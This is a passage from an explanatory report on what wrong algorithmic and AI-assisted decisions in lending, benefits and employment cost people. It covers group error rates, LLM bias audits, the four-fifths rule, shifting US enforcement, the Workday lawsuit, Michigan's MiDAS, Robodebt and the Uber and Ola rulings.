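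If the estimates hold up, they can help the lender decide which declines to review. Nine hundred declines from Group B contain 270 wrong ones, while the same number from Group A would contain about 141. Choosing cases for review by race could create a legal problem. It would be safer to find out what the wrongly declined people have in common, such as a short credit history, and choose cases on that basis.

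### Why one group gets more errors

A short credit history can produce this pattern without prejudice in the model. Imagine 1,000 applicants with almost nothing in their credit files, 800 of whom would repay. Their files contain too little to distinguish them, so the model gives each a 20% risk of default. The invented lender loses money on any loan with a risk above about 9%, so it refuses all 1,000. With fuller files, it could have identified many of the 800.

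In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores in the US mortgage market predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files held less information rather than because the model left out race. In their economic model of the market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. This is a modelled estimate, and the scores are several years old, but it suggests that better information can do more than a new cut-off. An underwriter can get some of that information by asking for a year of rent payments.

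Language models add another possible cause, since they may react to an applicant's name or other signs of identity. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same application several times and changing only that detail. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar candidates. The researchers estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

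In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) reported that models recommended refusing mortgages to Black applicants more often than to otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the model to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, however, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions stopped working in hiring tests once they added realistic details about the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring Black and female candidates.

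These audits measured AI outputs without a human reviewer, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The direction of the bias also changed with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. A published audit of a different set-up is therefore weak evidence about an employer's own tool. The employer would learn more by changing the names on 500 of its past CVs and running the original and changed versions through its own system with a real vacancy.

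However, changing names would not have uncovered the lender's problem. The lender might give two identical files the same score and still make far more errors in Group B, because files in that group contain less information. A deployer therefore needs to compare error rates between groups as well as test the effect of changing names.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known American test needs much less data. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, published *Title VII and AI* (2023) on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

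The rule applies to employment, but the lender's figures show how it works. Group B's approval rate is 55% and Group A's is 73.75%, a ratio of 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. With an error-free model, the ratio would have been 0.88.

In small groups, chance can decide the result. Suppose that 100 of the employer's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority group, and the ranking passes 50 people to the recruiter. If five of them are from the minority, both groups have a selection rate of 5%. If only four are, the ratio of the two rates falls to 0.78 and the employer fails. Even if group membership had no effect on who got through, four or fewer minority applicants would get through in about 43% of hiring rounds. In another 23%, seven or more would get through, and the majority would fall below the threshold.

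*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed mathematically that the rule can often signal discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also produced many false alarms, and adding a test of statistical significance removed many of them.

The regulation partly allows for this. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying. An employer with small groups should pool results from many rounds before drawing a conclusion.

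The rule's other limitation is that it compares how many people are selected but does not measure whether they were the right ones, and more data would not fix this. A lender could raise Group B's approval rate to match Group A's by approving Group B applicants at random, while still refusing many who would have repaid.

### The retreat of federal enforcement

The four-fifths rule supports a legal theory called disparate impact. Under this theory, a practice that applies to everyone alike can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. The US Supreme Court accepted the theory in 1971, but federal agencies have largely abandoned it since President Trump issued an executive order against it in April 2025.

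The EEOC told its staff to close most investigations that rested on disparate impact alone by the end of September 2025, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. People who had complained would get letters allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

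The guidelines may not last much longer. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw their interpretive parts, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Those parts probably include the four-fifths rule, although the text was not yet public. The agency planned to finish the final rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

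Title VII itself has not changed. Private applicants and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims, as National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains. The article also warns employers that federal agencies now use disparate-impact statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Credit law has moved further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, to state that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer-law organisation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that by then the CFPB had already stopped using disparate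 impact in its supervision and enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open the possibility that courts will disagree with the agency's reading.

The new rule also affects people who never apply. It narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The narrower ban would be hard to apply to marketing that never reaches Group B.

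This may affect whether anyone measures the lender's errors, though the same people would still bear them. A separate EEOC proposal would end employers' duty to keep hiring data by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that stopped collecting the data could not calculate its selection rates for each group, and a rejected applicant would struggle to calculate them too.

### One system, many employers

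All the figures so far describe one deployer at a time. They cannot show whether the same people are rejected everywhere.

Suppose a woman applies to ten employers and has a 20% chance of getting past each one's first screen. If the ten judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, it passes her everywhere or nowhere, and the chance of ten rejections is 80%. In both cases, she gets two interviews on average and each employer rejects 80% of applicants, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

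Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person?* They measure it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 11, or about seven. In their experiments, models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people.

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, modelled firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. If a shared ranking wrongly places a strong candidate near the bottom, every firm passes her over, whereas a firm with its own ranking might have noticed her. They proved that firms as a group can end up with worse hires even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method any one of them would otherwise use.

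In real hiring, the share of applicants rejected by all ten employers is probably between 11% and 80%. It is likely above 11% because human recruiters share prejudices, so their decisions were never independent, and below 80% because employers that buy the same software configure it differently and have different vacancies. If an applicant can't do the job, all ten rejections are correct. To find out how often qualified applicants are rejected by every employer, a researcher would have to follow the same applicants across many employers, and usually only the software supplier has that data.

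### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing how much of this a court can establish. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software, and every application failed. Some rejections arrived within minutes, and one came at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, according to *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* in Financial Express. He sued Workday in February 2023.

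Mobley and the other named plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants because of their race, sex, age or disability. In September 2026 they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so one trial could settle whether that logic discriminates. Part of the disability claim is that the software picks up signs such as employment gaps, which often go with illness.

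Workday denies all of the suit's claims. A spokesperson told ITPro, in the article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and look only at job qualifications. The company says its customers stay in control of hiring and that it tests its products for bias.

Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case go ahead. In July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Infobae reported in *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) that an order of 7 October confirmed this number. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and federal disability law, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. These rulings decide which claims may proceed,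 and no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the wider class, which could include millions of people, and to break up the age collective. It argues that employers switch on and configure the AI features themselves, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that these features scored or screened them. If the judge breaks up the age collective, its members could still sue individually. Bot Mutiny gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

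Workday's point about missing evidence is serious, because a person whom no AI output touched is not part of the affected population. But applicants are badly placed to supply that evidence, because only the supplier and its customers can say which applications a feature scored. Few such cases reach court, and experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest this may be because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

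Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company says the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this one because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software was biased. It would be more useful to compare all the applicants at both sets of employers and see whether older people did worse where the features were on, but Workday says the data the two sides have exchanged does not include anyone's age.

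## What does a wrong financial decision cost the person?

A count of the lender's 600 false declines shows how many people it wrongly refused, but not how much each of them lost. The loss varies from person to person, but wrong financial decisions fall into a rough order, from the least harmful to the most:

| Wrong decision | What the person loses | For how long | Does reversal restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
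| Irrelevant offer | A moment's attention, or a better offer she never sees | Minutes | There is little to restore |
| Reduced card limit | A reserve for emergencies | Until the lender raises it again | Yes, unless the emergency has already come |
| Worse price | Extra interest | The life of the loan | Yes, if the lender refunds the interest |
| Refused loan | The purchase, or the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere | Weeks to years | Only if the purchase could wait |
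| Refused mortgage | A particular home, and fees already paid | Months to years | Not if the seller has found another buyer |
| Frozen or closed account | Access to wages, and the means to pay rent and bills | Days to months | The money comes back, but a missed rent payment stays missed |
| False fraud finding or debt | Money, benefits, reputation and sometimes health | Years | Only the money |

The order describes a typical case, and a person's circumstances can change it. A lower card limit makes no difference to someone who never comes near it, but someone who was relying on the card to pay for a funeral may have to borrow from a much more expensive lender.

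A worse price is the easiest of these harms to measure and correct. A hypothetical borrower who pays 14% interest instead of 9% on a four-year, £8,000 loan pays about £940 more in total. A lender that finds the mistake can refund the difference. Refunds work less well for the harms further down the table, because something else often depended on the money arriving on time.

### What refused applicants lose

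To measure the harm of being refused a loan, researchers compare applicants who got different decisions only by chance or because they fell just on either side of a cut-off. Comparing all refused applicants with all accepted ones can't isolate that harm, because lenders accept the people they expect to do better.

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a randomized experiment with a South African lender whose loan officers made decisions with the help of a credit-scoring model. The officers identified 787 rejected applicants who had narrowly missed approval. Software then selected 325 of them at random for the officers to approve. The officers still used their own judgment, and 53% of this group got a loan, compared with 2% of the other 462. The loans were small and very expensive, with a median size of $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income, and an annual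 interest rate of 200%.

Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households. Applicants in the group that got a second look were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes, and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they reported more depression and stress. Since about half of them got a loan, the effect on those who did would be roughly twice the difference between the groups.

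Applicants who got a second look took out 28% more loans in total, so the other group had not made up for the refusal by borrowing elsewhere. Karlan and Zinman suggest that some borrowers may have used the money to keep their jobs when they had trouble with transport or a relative fell ill. The woman who needs a car is in a similar position.

*Credit and Income Inequality* (Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, 2020) studied 61,863 loan applications that 15,628 small-business owners made to a large European bank between 2002 and 2016. The bank lent to owners who scored above a cut-off and refused the rest. Five years later, owners who had just cleared the cut-off had incomes about 11% higher than those who had just missed it. The difference was 17% at the very bottom of the income distribution, 8% in the middle, and too small to distinguish from chance in the top tenth.

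The sample includes only owners who had no other bank, so an owner who could try a second bank would probably lose less. But the true loss could also be larger, because the data on later incomes come from later loan applications and leave out owners whose businesses failed and who never applied again.

The effect on new businesses can be severe. *How Much does Credit Matter for Small Business Success* (Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues, 2013) made a similar comparison at a US lender that used an automated algorithm to review start-ups' loan applications. Even a relatively small loan made a start-up much more likely to survive.

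A refusal can also affect later applications. A bank in Paraguay used a strict algorithmic rule to lend to people it could not assess by its usual methods. In *Does Formal Credit Lead to more Financial Inclusion or Distress*, Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) found that applicants who qualified had a large and lasting rise in credit-bureau enquiries, mostly from finance companies and cooperatives. In South Africa, applicants who got a second look were more likely to have a credit score 15 to 27 months later. Someone wrongly refused a first loan may therefore still have a thin credit file when they next apply, which makes another refusal more likely.

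These studies cover small cash loans and business loans. They give some reason to think that someone who is refused a car loan could lose her job as a result, but they can't show how often that happens, and they are not evidence about mortgages.

### When approval does the harm

Approving a loan can also harm the borrower, so lenders should not simply approve more people. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers*, studied short-term, high-cost loans in the UK. They also relied on cut-offs, and their data covered 99% of the loans that lenders approved over two years. Approval briefly eased people's finances and encouraged them to take on more credit. Over the following months, it caused a lasting rise in defaults and pushed borrowers over their overdraft limits.

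The South African loans were also very expensive, yet they seem to have helped. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. The UK study relied on credit files, which record missed payments but not whether someone kept a job or had enough to eat, so it could have missed such benefits. This can't be the whole explanation, because Karlan and Zinman also looked at credit scores and found no damage. The borrowers' alternatives probably matter too. At least some of the UK borrowers already had overdrafts, whereas the South African lender's customers typically could not borrow from a bank.

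Cheaper credit seems to do less damage. In *Distress deferred*, Chan, de Mauro and colleagues (2025) studied interest-free buy-now-pay-later credit for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The four largest providers set each customer's credit limit by score, so the researchers could compare people on either side of each cut-off. Their main results use 59 to 170 cut-offs, depending on the outcome, because the higher limit had little clear effect on borrowing at many of the others. Extra borrowing led to a modest rise in late buy-now-pay-later payments, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that it caused missed payments on other debts or wider financial distress.

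This study is also some of the better evidence on reduced limits. It suggests that a lower limit on interest-free credit protects few people from trouble with other debts, though it did not measure what people went without. Few providers charged late fees then, but more do now, so the same borrowing could be more harmful today.

### How likely must repayment be for a loan to help?

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of when a loan helps the borrower. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If *p* is her chance of repaying, the expected change in her score is:

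75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so the loan lowers her expected score if she is less likely than that to repay.

The hypothetical lender loses money, on average, on loans with less than about a 91% chance of repayment. An applicant with a 67% to 91% chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose.

The same formula gives the average effect on the groups of invented applicants in earlier examples:

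| Applicants | Share who would repay | Average change in score if the lender lends to them |
|---|---|---|
| The 7,000 the AI approves | 95% | +64 |
| The 1,000 with almost nothing in their credit files | 80% | +30 |
| The 540 whom underwriters approve after re-reading the declines | 56% | −25 |
| All 3,000 the AI declines | 20% | −105 |

The underwriters corrected half of the false declines, but 240 of the 540 people they approved would default, which is enough to lower the group's average score. To raise the average while approving the same 300 good borrowers, they would have to approve fewer than 150 people who would default, a wrongful override rate of about 6% instead of 10%.

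An average can also hide serious losses. The 1,000 applicants with thin files gain overall, but 200 of them would default and lose 150 points each.

Liu and colleagues assumed the 75 and 150 points rather than measuring them. They also assumed that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, which makes refusal look harmless. They note that a lender could include the harm of refusal, and doing so can change the answer a great deal. If missing out on the loan did as much damage as a 60-point fall, the loan would be worth having at any chance of repayment above 40%.

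The researchers used the model to test fairness rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. In one simulation, a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan. When the bank had to approve Black and white applicants at the same rate, it lent to so many Black applicants who were unlikely to repay that the group's average score fell. A rule that equalised approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned from a repaid loan, as it does for the invented lender, neither rule lowered the average. A lender that wants to close a gap in approval rates therefore needs to know how likely the extra borrowers are to repay.

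### Frozen and closed accounts

A wrongly frozen account can harm a customer within hours. If a bank's fraud model flags a payment on Thursday and the bank freezes the account, the customer may be unable to pay her rent on Friday. Even if the bank releases the money the following week, she may already be in arrears. If the bank closes the account, she also has to find another bank, and she may not know what to tell it if the first one gave no reason.

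Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of wrongful account closures. UK banks closed a record of nearly 500,000 accounts, according to GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, but that figure includes justified closures. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, are a narrower measure. It received almost 3,900 complaints about closures in the year to April 2024, up 44% from the year before. It ruled for the customer in 36% of the cases it decided, Today in the Markets reported.

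More recent figures are less specific. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints across all financial products in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all closures, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, and many people with a good case never complain. The figures also don't show how many closures began with an AI output.

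New UK rules require banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain why. The rules have some exemptions and apply only to accounts opened after 28 April 2026, so most existing customers don't benefit. Ninety days is long enough to move a salary and some direct debits. An account freeze usually comes without warning, and the EU AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk credit category.

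### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The agency also ran it on six years of older claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency therefore accused some people of fraud over benefits they had received as early as 2007.

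MiDAS issued findings of fraud itself instead of only flagging suspicious claims for staff to investigate, and large fines and penalties followed automatically. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the results, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

The state auditor found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so many could not appeal in time. Appeals upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

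The agency collected aggressively, sometimes by taking money from people's pay. Jason Doss, a worker in suburban Detroit, kept a record of every sum the state took and told Bridge Magazine that it was "like being robbed". A woman who spoke to the magazine had declared bankruptcy.

The automated findings continued until August 2015. A first state review of more than 20,000 of them found that 93% were wrong. This best-known figure applies to findings made without human review. The agency's full review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Both percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all claimants, and neither measures how much real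 fraud the system missed.

The state settled one lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing that the agency would notify people of accusations and give them time to respond (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). But it fought a second lawsuit, filed in 2015, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

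About 3,200 people joined the settlement, or an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost. But most of the people MiDAS accused were not eligible, because the settlement covered only those whose pay or other assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Suspicion of fraud can cost people money even when no fraud is found. According to an audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the same agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for their money.

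### What repayment could not restore in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the government averaged their annual income from tax records across the year and compared the result with their reports.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights fails for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Even if she had claimed benefits only while out of work and reported her income correctly, the averaging could produce a debt.

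The robodebt scheme told 526,000 people to repay money they did not owe, according to Eureka Street. The government could cancel a debt or refund a payment, but it could not undo some of the harm. The Royal Commission devoted a chapter of its report to suicides associated with the scheme. Commissioner Catherine Holmes said the scheme was "responsible for heartbreak and harm" to the families of people who had taken their own lives (National Indigenous Times, *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*). Departments sometimes reviewed the individual case after a death, but the deaths did not lead them to review the whole scheme.

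### Fixed rules and current AI

Both systems seem to have relied largely on fixed rules. Robodebt's averaging was simple division, and the Michigan audit refers to rules in MiDAS. Their error rates are therefore poor evidence of how often a current AI model would be wrong. A model that learns from past cases could well be more accurate than an income average, but it could also be harder to check. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could see why it would fail for casual workers, whereas a learned model's mistakes may not follow any rule a person can read.

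Better accuracy would not necessarily prevent a result like Michigan's. If 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones classifies about 95% of all claims correctly. But it flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

How much those 4,950 people lose depends on what the agency does with the flag. If a caseworker reads the file first and the agency pays the claim in the meantime, most of them may never know they were flagged. If the agency penalizes them automatically, as Michigan's did, they may spend years trying to get their money back.

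## What does a wrong employment decision cost the person?

A wrong decision about work can cost someone anything from a slim chance of an interview to their whole income. In a typical case, the harms run roughly in this order, from the least serious to the most:

| Wrong decision | What the person loses | Would she know? | What a correction restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert not shown | The chance to apply | No | Little, once someone else has the job |
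| Application ranked low | The chance that anyone reads it | Only that she did not get the job | The chance, if the post is still open |
| Interview refused | A better chance of the job | Yes, but perhaps not why | The chance, if the post is still open |
| Shifts or pay cut | Part of her income | Usually, though a lower rate can be hard to spot | The pay, but not a bill she missed |
| Poor appraisal | A bonus or pay rise, and her managers' confidence | Usually | The rating, but not decisions that relied on it |
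| Promotion missed | Higher pay and experience | Yes, if she applied | The difference in pay, but rarely the post |
| Suspension | Some or all of her pay, and her reputation | Yes | The pay, but perhaps not the reputation |
| Dismissal | Her income, and sometimes a licence, visa or home | Yes | The job, if the employer takes her back |

Even a modest cut in shifts is more serious than a refused interview, because workers may have already committed the lost pay to rent or childcare, while applicants lose a chance at a job they did not have.

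A small but lasting pay cut can cost a worker more than a short suspension. If she earns £500 a week, a week's unpaid suspension costs her £500, while a 5% pay cut costs her £1,300 over a year. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) The cost of a poor appraisal can also grow over time, because managers may later use it to decide bonuses, promotions and redundancies. If someone corrects the rating a year later, those decisions still stand unless the employer remakes them.

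### How much one rejection matters

The cost of a false rejection depends mostly on how long the applicant must wait for another offer. Suppose two women are each wrongly rejected for a job paying £2,000 a month after tax, and each has a 10% chance of an offer whenever she applies elsewhere. One lives in a city and finds ten suitable vacancies a month, so she can expect another offer in about a month. The other has an unusual trade in a small town, where a suitable vacancy comes up every two months, so her expected wait is 20 months. The rejection costs the first woman about £2,000 in lost pay and the second about £40,000.

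Most people whom a ranking wrongly rejects lose only a chance of getting the job. The invented employer hires 10 of the 50 applicants its recruiter sees, so an applicant wrongly left out of the 50 loses, on average, a 20% chance of being hired. Her expected loss would be £400 in the city and £8,000 in the small town.

These sums leave out unemployment benefits and assume that each employer judges her independently, which may not be true if the employers use the same software.

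Some jobs provide much more than pay. A trainee who can't get a supervised position may be unable to qualify for the professional licence her career requires. A care worker whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she loses her job and can't find another sponsor in time. A live-in caretaker who loses his job also loses his home. An employer usually knows which of its jobs come with a visa or a home, so it can identify these cases before using an AI system in decisions about them.

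### What workers lose when they lose a job

The best evidence on the harm of losing a job comes from mass layoffs, in which a firm cuts a large part of its workforce. Workers who lose their jobs this way are less likely to have already been struggling or ill than workers dismissed individually.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses administrative records from Pennsylvania to compare the quarterly earnings of workers who left distressed firms after at least six years there with those of workers who kept their jobs throughout the period. The workers who left had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. These losses varied only slightly with age and sex, but more with the local labour market and the worker's former industry.

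At that rate, someone who would have earned £30,000 a year loses £7,500 a year, including in years when she has a new job. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the study compared displaced workers with people who kept the same job through a bad decade for their region, and those people are luckier than most.

Losing a job also seems to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to US death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, mortality in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. The effect fell sharply over time, but 20 years later the annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If an increase of that size lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

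The absolute risk is smaller than the percentages suggest. If 3 in 1,000 similar men would normally die in a year, an increase of 50% to 100% means 1.5 to 3 extra deaths per 1,000. That added risk is small for one worker but serious when an employer dismisses thousands. The estimates cover only men with long service in one American state, not women or people who had just started a job.

### Why a wrongful dismissal may cost more or less

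A worker wrongly dismissed for fraud may fare worse than one who loses her job in a mass layoff. Employers know that a plant closure puts good workers out of a job, so they have little reason to hold it against an applicant. A dismissal for fraud is much harder to explain at an interview, even if it was a mistake. The worker dismissed for fraud may also get no redundancy pay, and some benefit systems penalise people who lose a job through misconduct.

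In other ways she may be better off. A mass layoff puts hundreds of people with similar skills into the same local labour market at once, often when their whole industry is shrinking. Someone who loses her job alone in a healthy economy competes with fewer people for more vacancies. She may also have been in the job for only a few months, and so have less seniority and specialised experience to lose. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses began before workers left, which suggests that some of the harm came from the firm's decline rather than from losing the job.

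The loss therefore varies widely. A worker on £30,000 who finds an equally good job after three months loses £7,500. If she instead earns 25% less for ten years, she loses £75,000. An employer has no good reason to assume the lower figure for a 58-year-old machinist in a town with one factory.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Ride-hailing companies can end a driver's work by deactivating their app account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases about how Uber and Ola Cabs used software to deactivate drivers' accounts and manage drivers in other ways. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' data rights, brought the cases in support of drivers in Britain and one in Portugal.

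Four drivers complained that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the decision, and that its protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the two employees also had to agree. The lower court had accepted in 2021, based on that description, that people made the decisions.

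The appeal court wanted evidence of what Uber's reviewers had done, but Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Krakow had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a trade-press report that draws largely on the drivers' side. The court held that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

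The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. Neither his interview nor the breach of Article 22 in the other three cases shows whether Uber was right about the drivers.

The second case concerned access to the data behind Uber's pay and ride-allocation systems. The court found that dynamic pricing "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent", because each decision helps determine their income, even though a single fare matters little. It ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work. The same reasoning applies to an employer that uses software to assign shifts, since a worker can lose a large part of her income even if no single shift matters much.

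Ola used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings when it allocated rides and fares. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes an earlier ruling on another Ola system, which automatically penalised drivers for rides it classified as invalid. On appeal, the court told Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling.

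Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The court called these objections disproportionate to the harm of unexplained dismissals and penalties, according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. The companies could still protect their secrets by giving only partial information, such as the factors in a decision and their overall weight.

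In the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, however, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score, the worker may have no right to learn how the score worked. The driver whom Uber interviewed was in this position, and the court refused his request for an explanation.

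Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The drivers had to wait even longer for an explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. By then, at least two and a half years had passed since Uber deactivated the drivers.

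Drivers in this position rely on data protection law partly because they may lack an employee's protection against dismissal. Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the same appeal court declined to treat all Uber drivers in the Netherlands as employees. Some laws now require a person to make dismissal decisions.

### Uber's 2026 fine and the dispute over pay

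The dispute over deactivations has since become much more expensive for Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined about €825 million in 2026. According to *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*, a Bulgarian news report in 24 Chasa, the regulator objected that Uber had deactivated drivers automatically without enough notice or human oversight. Uber said it would appeal.

Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam over pay, in a claim covering drivers in the UK, the Netherlands and five other European countries, Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Uber used to pay drivers a base fare plus fixed rates for time and distance, and kept a 25% commission. Software now sets the pay for each trip. The claimants say it uses a driver's past behaviour to predict the lowest offer that driver would accept, so two drivers may see different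 offers for the same trip. Uber denies this and says pay depends on the trip, traffic and demand, not on the individual driver.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, gives preliminary estimates from Oxera, an economics consultancy that the claimants hired. Oxera used records of completed trips, which the claimants obtained through data-access requests:

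| | Share of drivers in the data who lost income | Their average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 66.7% | £5,337 |
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |

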